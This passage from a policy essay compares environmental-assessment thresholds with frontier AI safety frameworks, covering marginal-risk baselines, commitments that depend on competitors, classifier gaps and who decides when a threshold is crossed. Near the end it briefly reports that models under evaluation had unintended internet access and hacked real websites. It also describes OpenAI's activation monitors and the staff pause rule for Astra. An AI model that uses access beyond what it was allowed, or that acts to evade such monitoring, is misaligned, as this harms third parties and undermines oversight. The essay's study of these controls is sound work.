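| The old airport, with its expected growth | 54 − 48 = 6 |
| The old airport at the time of the study | 54 − 31 = 23 |
| A park with no aircraft overhead | 54 + 250 = 304 |

The last row assumes that other traffic stays at 250. The FAA used the first baseline and concluded that the new airport would add only about 2 percent to the total (6 of 304). The Grand Canyon Trust, an environmental group, wanted a comparison with natural quiet. Aircraft passing directly overhead reached 45 to 65 decibels, while background noise in the park was often in the low 20s. The Trust's expert said a commercial jet was 4 to 23 times as loud as the natural surroundings.

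The judges accepted that the FAA might have produced "a splendid incremental analysis", but nobody could tell whether another 2 percent was significant without knowing how much noise the park already had. The FAA had addressed cumulative impacts in one sentence, saying it knew of no factors that could cause any. It had not assessed the combined noise of the other 250 flights, the air tours and the planned expansion of other airports.

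The court told the FAA to assess the total noise and make a new determination, but did not decide that the noise was significant. *FAA Issues Record of Decision Approving Construction of New St. George*, a notice from the law firm Kaplan Kirsch, reports that the agency approved the airport again in August 2006. The Trust had won a fuller study and a delay of more than four years.

### Baselines that rise with the damage

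If each assessor treats all earlier harm as part of the baseline, the same addition looks smaller every time. Suppose a river naturally carries 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year and every new factory adds another 10. The law requires a full study only if a factory raises the current load by more than 10 percent. The first factory doubles the load and needs a study. The tenth raises it from 100 tonnes to 110, which is exactly 10 percent, so neither it nor any later factory needs one. If the fish die at 150 tonnes, the load reaches that level with the fourteenth factory, which raises it by about 7 percent.

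The test becomes easier to pass as the river gets dirtier. Asking about absolute harm, as the court did in *Hanly*, would catch the fourteenth factory if someone knows that the fish die at 150 tonnes, but nobody knows the equivalent point for AI.

A developer that compares its new model with the best AI already available has the same problem, because every release, including those by its rivals, raises the baseline for the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this for certain weapons thresholds by using baselines from 2021 and 2023, respectively. But a company that finds its model over a threshold still has to decide whether to go ahead, and it may then compare the model with what its rivals offer that year.

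### Rules for relying on marginal risk

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is often sensible to consider. If anyone can already download a model that gives good advice on growing a pathogen, a second model with the same ability may add very little risk.

Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks from a rival's model, but the rival could withdraw the model and a government could restrict both companies.

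Anthropic's policy requires both comparisons in *Hanly*. For each threat, the company reports the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds and determines that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, it must also publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must discuss any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

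If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and then inform both bodies.

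These rules make public an argument that a company could otherwise make in private. However, Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major or minor role. If it judged the industry's risk to be moderate, it would not have to make any of the extra disclosures. A drafter could easily close this gap by requiring these disclosures whenever a company mentions a competitor's model in its reasons for going ahead.

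### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those over its threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
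| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also makes no promise to delay when it lacks clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which it expects to happen often.

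*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the history of these terms. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

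The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Safeguards depended on competitors under both versions, but the default applies when nobody is sure what competitors are doing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the policy had always included warnings of such changes, though he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

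Other developers have similar terms. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but if the least careful developer keeps weakening its safeguards, OpenAI can keep weakening its own as long as they remain slightly more protective.

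In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta made the threshold itself depend on what other models can do. Its 2025 "Critical" level covers a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so, read literally, a second model with the same ability would not meet it.

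### Whether one developer's pause would help

Anthropic defends such terms by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

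Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have carried out its earlier promise to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had retained both the promise and the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that the added risk was small "even when it wasn't".

The objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Two companies may each cite the other as the reason for going ahead. Both could be right that pausing alone would achieve little, even though everyone would be safer if both paused. The 2026 policy doesn't remove the incentive to understate marginal risk, although publishing the argument makes a bad one easier to criticise.

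A company's rivals also respond to what it does, so the baseline they set can shift. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. Anthropic could then point to those weaker commitments to justify going ahead. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

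### Ten developers, each under the limit

A simple example with invented figures shows how much harm a test of individual developers can miss. Suppose each of ten developers adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, and the law allows any developer to proceed if it adds no more than 0.5 percent. All ten pass easily. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

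1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.00996,

or about 1 percent, which is twice the limit. Over ten years the chance rises to about 9.5 percent. The sixth developer is the one that takes the yearly total above 0.5 percent, but it is no more dangerous than the first.

The same figures help test Anthropic's defence. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the yearly risk falls from about 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The other nine would cancel this reduction if each raised its risk from 0.1 to about 0.111 percent. The defence is therefore plausible if a pause would make competitors at least 11 percent more dangerous, for example because the paused company's safety research no longer reaches them. A company that relies on the defence should have to give evidence of an effect of roughly that size.

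Marginal risk is even more misleading when models are interchangeable. Suppose the whole 1 percent comes from attackers who need one capable model and would accept any of the ten. If one developer withdraws its model, the attackers use another and the risk stays at 1 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and a regulator who adds up the ten figures will get zero, although the models together create a risk of 1 percent.

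### Absolute limits, frozen baselines and shared budgets

Several methods can stop developers from using one another as an excuse. The table applies a 0.5 percent limit to both versions of the example. For interchangeable models, it assumes that attackers split evenly among the ten.

| What the assessor measures | Ten separate risks | Ten interchangeable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk added to today's other models | 0.1%: passes | 0%: passes |
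| Absolute risk through the developer's own model | 0.1%: passes | 0.1%: passes |
| Risk added to a world frozen before all ten models | 0.1%: passes | 1%: fails |
| Total risk from all ten developers | 1%: fails | 1%: fails |

The simplest remedy is an absolute limit on each developer, which applies regardless of what competitors do. However, it does not account for the number of developers. A regulator could lower the limit to 0.05 percent for ten companies, but would have to lower it again whenever another company entered the market.

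A baseline frozen at a date works well for interchangeable models. The assessor imagines the world before any of them existed and adds only the model under review. All the attackers would then use that model, so the assessor attributes the full 1 percent to it, even though nine others now exist. However, a frozen baseline cannot be used to add up separate risks, so all ten developers still pass in the first version of the example.

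It is better to freeze only the AI models in the baseline, as Anthropic does for novel weapons. Laboratory equipment and vaccines change too, and an assessor who held everything at its 2021 state would attribute some of their effects to AI. Even with only the models frozen, ordinary models will eventually exceed the threshold, so the duties attached to it must be ones that developers can keep meeting for years.

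A shared risk budget deals with both versions because it sets the total first. The US Clean Water Act already works this way. Regulators calculate the most of a pollutant that a damaged river can receive and still meet its quality standard, then divide that amount among factories, sewage works, farm runoff and other sources, keeping some back as a margin of safety. In the example, a budget of 0.5 percent with a margin of 0.1 percentage points would leave 0.4 percent, or 0.04 percent for each of the ten developers, so each would have to cut its risk by 60 percent.

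In areas with fairly clean air, the Clean Air Act fixes a baseline at a set date and a budget for how much new sources may together raise the concentration of a pollutant above it. For sulphur dioxide, the annual average may rise by 2 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and by 20 in most other areas. A new factory cannot count pollution from factories built since the baseline date as part of the background, because that pollution has already used some of the budget.

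Inspectors can't sample a yearly chance of catastrophe the way they sample air and water. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a weak basis for telling one company to stop and another to continue. Somebody would also have to divide the budget. Equal shares would encourage companies to split up to claim more, while shares based on size would protect the largest companies from newcomers. A developer in a country outside the scheme could ignore its share.

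A shared budget therefore needs a regulator with authority over all the main developers, and better risk estimates than anyone has now. Until then, a company can separate its finding about a model's danger from its decision to proceed. It would use a frozen baseline to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and cite competitors only afterwards, in a published explanation of why it is proceeding despite the result. The finding would stay on the record, and a regulator could add it to those of the other developers.

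## Deciding what crossing triggers and whether safeguards count

When an assessor finds that a project or model has crossed a threshold, the duties that the drafter attached to that threshold take effect. The table lists six kinds of duty, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | Environmental law | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify | Under the Espoo Convention, a country tells its neighbours about a project that could significantly harm them | A developer tells the European Commission within two weeks that its model has met the EU compute threshold |
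| Study | A US agency writes an environmental impact statement | Under the EU AI Act, a developer evaluates its model for systemic risks |
| Publish | The agency releases a draft for public comment | Under California's SB 53, a developer publishes a report when it releases a frontier model |
| Protect | A Californian agency adopts feasible measures to lessen the harm | OpenAI adds safeguards before releasing a model at its "High" level |
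| Seek approval | Under the EU Habitats Directive, a project needs an authority's finding that it will not harm a protected site | Anthropic's board approves any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Stop | The US Endangered Species Act barred the completion of a dam | Before 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready |

Crossing NEPA's significance threshold triggers only a study and its publication. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service expected development around a proposed ski resort in Washington State to reduce the local mule deer herd by 15 percent, while state officials feared the herd would shrink by half. The Ninth Circuit required a complete plan for reducing the harm before the agency issued a permit. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agency had to discuss possible measures in reasonable detail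 but did not have to adopt any. Under NEPA, the agency could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

A duty to stop is the other extreme. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act barred the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing the Tellico Dam, which would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. The dam was nearly finished, at a cost of more than $100 million, and Congress exempted it the following year. An AI company can change its own policy, and it may do the same if stopping becomes too expensive.

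### How a heavy duty discourages findings

The organisation that decides whether a threshold has been crossed is often the one that would have to meet the obligation it triggers. GAO reported that the US Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for an impact statement between 2003 and 2012, compared with $65,000 for an environmental assessment. An agency that is unsure whether an effect is significant can therefore save money, and often years, by finding that it is not.

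The incentive grows with the duty. Suppose that admitting a model is over a threshold would cost a company $300 million in delays, and that outsiders have a 5 percent chance of exposing a false denial. A company that cared only about money would tell the truth only if exposure cost it more than

$300 million ÷ 0.05 = $6 billion.

If admitting it triggered only a $3 million study, the prospect of losing $60 million would be enough.

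Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old version, if the company declared that a model had reached a higher threshold, it could have had to adopt very burdensome safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare it. Companies don't always act on this incentive. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra's hacking ability, although this brought heavy restrictions on its own research.

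### The mitigated finding

An agency can also avoid a full impact statement by issuing a mitigated finding of no significant impact. It accepts that the project would have significant effects as first proposed, but concludes that promised measures will keep them below the threshold.

In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies not to rely on mitigation measures to avoid an environmental impact statement unless a law required the measures or the original proposal included them. The courts were more permissive. In *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let the Forest Service approve exploratory drilling in grizzly bear habitat without a statement, because the agency's conditions on the drilling would protect the bears. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a statement only for significant effects, so none was needed if the conditions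 worked.

The law professor Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that these findings can protect the environment in a way a full study cannot, because an agency that wants to avoid the expense of an impact statement has to make its project less harmful. An agency that writes the statement may still approve the harmful version, as in *Robertson*. However, agencies make these findings before construction, based on predictions, and may never check whether the predictions came true.

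In January 2011 the council issued guidance on this problem, telling agencies to promise only measures they had the legal authority to carry out and could expect to fund. Agencies were to describe the measures in the finding and make them enforceable, for example as permit conditions. In important cases they were also to monitor whether the builder had carried out the measures and whether they worked. If a measure failed and the effects became significant, the agency was to consider a new review, provided it still had a decision to make about the project.

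That last condition matters a great deal because an agency has few decisions left once it has allowed a road to be built. The guidance was also not binding. In 2024 the council required monitoring plans for mitigated findings, but it has since withdrawn that rule. Since 1989, California has required public agencies to monitor or report on the measures they adopt.

### A cable and 300 mussels

The EU's rule for protected wildlife sites is nearly the opposite. In *People Over Wind* (2018), Coillte, Ireland's state forestry company, planned to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the grid. The work could have washed silt into rivers where the Nore pearl mussel lived. The mussel's adult population had fallen from about 20,000 in 1991 to an estimated 300. Coillte's consultants acknowledged the risk but concluded at the screening stage that protective measures made a full assessment unnecessary.

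The Court of Justice held that the Habitats Directive did not allow authorities to consider measures intended to avoid or reduce harm to the site during screening. A project that needs such measures would probably have significant effects without them, so it should get the full assessment. In that assessment, the authority does count the measures, but it must examine them closely and may approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed.

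One objection is that this wastes effort on projects with simple, reliable protections, such as a silt fence, that may not need an expert study. It can also encourage developers to describe protections as part of the design. The Court addressed this in *Eco Advocacy* (2023), a case about drainage for a housing scheme in Ireland. It held that screening can count features that are standard for that type of project if the developer did not include them to protect the site.

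The rule does not cover all EU environmental law. An authority screening a project under the EIA Directive may take protective measures into account, but must name them in its decision. The stricter rule applies where the harm may be irreversible and the final decision can be a refusal, which makes it the better model for dangerous AI capabilities.

### Capability before safeguards, risk after them

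Frontier safety frameworks already have two stages like those in *People Over Wind*. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do before safeguards, and a risk threshold on the harm expected once they are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to discuss whether it has crossed its capability thresholds and to report the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar division, with Safeguards Reports and an advisory group that assesses the remaining risk before deployment.

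Assessing a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards preserves information. If a company announces only that a model's risk is low, outsiders cannot tell whether the model lacks dangerous capabilities or has one that a single filter is holding back. The second case calls for much stronger security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

It is not always clear whether a safeguard should count in a capability test. Removing virology papers from the training data changes the model's abilities because it never learns the material, while a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones, leaves those abilities unchanged. A drafter could count a safeguard only if it would still work after someone stole the weights and spent a modest sum on retraining them. Data filtering might meet that condition, but classifiers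 and account checks would not. Most training to refuse requests would also fail, because retraining can often remove it cheaply.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 version requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

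OpenAI put these duties into practice with Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold. A recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was another reason for caution. Much of the work on Astra remained paused until it could move to more secure systems, but some training and evaluation continued under the strictest controls. Continuing that work fits the framework only if the new controls amounted to the missing Critical standard.

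The monitoring shows how demanding a duty to protect can be. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation being checked. After 7 August, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

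According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also planned to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. If the same basic duties apply to every frontier run, a company gains less by denying that one of its models has crossed a capability threshold.

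Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, also relies on safety cases. When a model reaches a relevant capability level, the company reviews a safety case for it before external release. For some levels concerning automated AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Deployment can go ahead once the company's own governance body decides the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework is clearer about stopping development, but both companies judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough.

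### Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divided the duties at each threshold into two columns, one for the company's own plans and one for industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
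| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND Security Level 4 |
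| Sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and improve its alignment and safeguard testing | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious staff and the models' own goals, probably with Level 4 |

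ASL-3 includes classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection of the model weights. Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. It does not say this about the other two thresholds, where the recommended security is much stricter.

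Besides the incentive not to declare a crossing and the argument that one careful company cannot make the industry safe, Anthropic gave the practical reason that it had found listing specific controls for future models too rigid. It now prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. Williams and Freund add that Karnofsky stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and considered RAND's highest security level currently impossible to achieve.

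Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. He also objects that nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own safety argument, since a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that the argument is strong.

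The objection about releases is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. But the policy specifies no finding that would oblige the officer to refuse. As for the broken promise, the old policy did contain an escape clause, but someone relying on that policy could still have expected Anthropic to point to a particular competitor before lowering its safeguards. That exception is much narrower than removing the general duty in advance.

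Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but giving their own views, disliked the change at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that its new risk reports explain decisions about internal models in a way no other company's do. They worry most that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release.

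They think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a set capability level. These suggestions are sensible because a company could keep such promises and still compete. The rewrite reduced the incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold mainly by making the resulting duty lighter. Letting someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed would address the same incentive without lightening the duty.

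### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Anthropic's plan for known weapons depends heavily on its classifiers, so its rating of the remaining risk is no more reliable than the evidence that the classifiers are running. In August 2026, the company disclosed that they had not been running on some of its systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off logging, so the conversations never reached the usual reviewers. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even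 the less sophisticated kind of weapon-maker that Anthropic plans for.

Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the dangerous conversations.

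The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, and that report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report's security findings, also notes the correction. Anthropic did not need to change its judgement of what the models could do, because that judgement had never depended on the classifiers. If it had recorded only a combined finding that its models were below a risk threshold, the whole finding would have been in doubt.

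An invented example shows how much a gap can matter. Suppose an unprotected model would add 200 expected deaths a year, the limit is 20, and classifiers prevent 95 percent of the harm. The remaining 10 deaths are within the limit. If the classifiers miss a tenth of the traffic and attackers are spread evenly, the figure becomes

200 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 29,

which is over the limit. If the attackers all find the unprotected route, it returns to 200.

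The 2011 guidance separated checking whether a measure is in place from checking whether it works. Anthropic's bug bounties and attack exercises mostly check whether it works. They can show that a classifier is hard to fool without revealing that some conversations never pass through it. A simple daily check would be to send a harmless test message through every route to the model and confirm that the classifier blocks it, as it should. Logging should also run separately from blocking, so that one setting cannot disable both.

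Another failure went unnoticed, as the classifier gap had. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The company concluded from the classifier gap that similar problems were more likely than it had thought.

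If a rule lets safeguards count toward a finding that a model is below a risk threshold, the finding should lapse when those safeguards fail. The developer would have to restore the protection within a fixed time or shut off access through the unprotected route, and recalculate the risk for the whole period of the failure. Agencies applying the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) often can't correct a finding that relied on mitigation once construction is over, but an AI developer can still shut off access to a model it runs on its own servers.

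## Making the determination: who decides, and on what evidence

To make a determination, an assessor gathers evidence about the project or model, compares it with the threshold, decides how to handle remaining doubt and records the reasons. An assessor with a stake in the answer may not look for evidence at all. Even honest assessors can apply the same threshold and disagree, because they looked for different evidence or weighed doubt differently.

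### Landholders who refer themselves

Under Australia's main environmental statute, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999, the person planning a project first judges whether it is likely to have a significant impact on a nationally protected species or place. If it is, they must refer it to the federal government, which decides whether it needs a full assessment.

*Agriculture and the EPBC Act* (2026), a guide from the federal regulator, the National EPA, sets out the steps for farmers. A farmer first checks whether the clearing is exempt, for example because it continues a lawful use of the land from before July 2000. If not, the farmer estimates the risk. A farmer can go ahead with low-risk work without telling the regulator. One who is uncertain should talk to the regulator, and one who expects a significant impact should submit a referral.

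*Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward et al., 2019) examined the results of this system by combining remote-sensing data on forest and woodland with maps of where 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities could occur. Australia lost over 7.7 million hectares of this potential habitat to clearing between 2000 and 2017, and more than 93 percent of that clearing was never referred to the federal government. The koala lost about a million hectares, or 2.3 percent of its potential habitat, and the Mount Cooper striped skink lost a quarter.

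The 93 percent is not a rate of lawbreaking, because potential habitat includes land where a species could live but may not, and some of the clearing was probably exempt or too minor to count as significant. The figure also doesn't separate farmers who honestly found no significant impact from farmers who never asked whether there was one.

*Deforestation for agriculture in Queensland 2018 to 2020*, from the Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, tried to exclude minor clearing by counting only clearing above an indicative threshold based on averages of the regulator's past decisions. It still found 364,221 hectares with no sign of a referral, spread over 5,018 parcels of land, an average of about 73 hectares each. An average of past decisions is not the legal test, but clearing on that scale is hard to dismiss as trivial.

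Officials may have examined a smaller share than Ward and colleagues' figure implies. The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Fast Tracking Extinction* (2018) describes an earlier University of Queensland analysis that found 10 percent of the lost habitat in areas that had been through federal assessment. It cautions that the assessed project did not necessarily cause the loss there.

Reforms in late 2025 narrowed the exemption for continuing uses, though farmers still assess their own clearing. The exemption no longer covers land that has gone 15 years without clearing, or land within 50 metres of a watercourse that drains to the Great Barrier Reef.

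Ward and colleagues could count the unreferred clearing years later because lost forest is visible from above. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect that an AI developer skipped a test or misread one. A regulator told only about models over the threshold will not know how many others there were, so a drafter should require developers to file every determination, including those that place a model below it.

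### Moving the decision out of the company

Developers vary widely in how thoroughly they test for dangerous capabilities. The best evidence about weapons comes from a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and found no published information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Those companies may have tested in private, but Ho and Berg point out that developers have a reason to test too little.

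One remedy is to let outsiders check the company's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception, and nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. An audit today can therefore catch mistakes and omissions, but probably not a determined effort to hide a result.

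Members of the US Congress want to give the government a larger role in making the determination. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three similarly structured proposals, none of which is law. They would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would decide, and how |
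| --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | A developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | The regulator could block dangerous models, but the act would set no binding federal safety standards |

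A developer that needs a regulator's approval to release a model has good reason to hand over its evidence early, because the model can't be released until the regulator acts. If the developer decides for itself, the model is released unless someone intervenes. Approval before release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, but evaluators inside the company could see those too.

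Government assessors have their own biases. An official who approves a model that later does great harm will take the blame, but few people will notice if a useful model arrives six months late. The regulator would also need staff who understand the tests, and the companies can pay such people far more.

Some of this is already happening without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes embedded evaluators, and his company, Anthropic, has begun working with some voluntarily. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards, because voluntary transparency is limited to what companies allow.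 Evaluators will also find it easier to report bad news if the company cannot revoke their access.

### One good argument, or the balance of the evidence

The choice of assessor matters less when the rule on evidence leaves little room for the assessor's preferences, as in California. Under CEQA's fair argument test, one argument supported by substantial evidence that an effect may be significant is enough to require a full report.

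The test goes back to *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1974), in which the city had allowed exploratory oil drilling in Pacific Palisades without a report. Substantial evidence includes facts, reasonable assumptions based on facts, and expert opinion supported by facts. Speculation doesn't count, and neither does opposition alone. Neighbours can supply the evidence if the subject needs no special expertise. In *Keep Our Mountains Quiet v. County of Santa Clara* (2015), a consultant had predicted that weddings at a rural property would stay within the county's noise standards, but neighbours who had heard earlier weddings there described the disturbance. An appeals court held that their testimony was enough to require a full report.

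Under NEPA, the agency weighs the evidence on both sides. It may prefer its own experts to outside ones if it explains why, and courts usually defer to it. Suppose nine biologists expect a dam to leave a fishery unharmed, while a tenth, with good data, expects the fishery to collapse. A California agency would have to write the full report, whereas a federal agency could answer the tenth biologist's points and then find no significant impact. Judge Friendly, dissenting in *Hanly*, favoured a full statement whenever harm was fairly arguable, which would have brought NEPA much closer to California's rule.

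The Californian test produces more false alarms. If each of ten careful experts has a 5 percent chance of wrongly predicting serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40.

Critics of CEQA complain that opponents of new housing exploit this sensitivity to delay projects. Requiring a study that has a 40 percent chance of being unnecessary may still be acceptable, but a halt with the same odds is much harder to defend.

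The fair argument test therefore fits the early steps best for AI. A developer could promise to run its full set of tests, with interim safeguards in place, whenever one outside tester gives well-supported reasons to think a model is over a threshold. But the test works in California because outsiders can read the agency's proposed finding and respond to it. Much of the evidence about a model's weapons-related abilities is confidential, so in practice only testers the developer has chosen could make the argument.

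### Exceeding the limit in British Columbia

Even when a predicted harm exceeds a numerical threshold, assessors may be able to argue that it is insignificant. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten recent assessments from British Columbia. Assessors had used quantitative thresholds for fewer than 10 percent of valued components, which are the features an assessment covers, such as air quality or a fish population. They relied mostly on reasoned argument. In every case where the predicted harm exceeded a threshold, they found a reason to call it insignificant.

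Assessors sometimes argued that the harm would be local or brief, or that the area was already over the limit. They also cited uncertainty in their predictions, or replaced the threshold with a looser one. Any of these can be fair in a particular case, since a few dusty days near a mine may do no lasting damage, but it is harder to believe that every exceedance was harmless.

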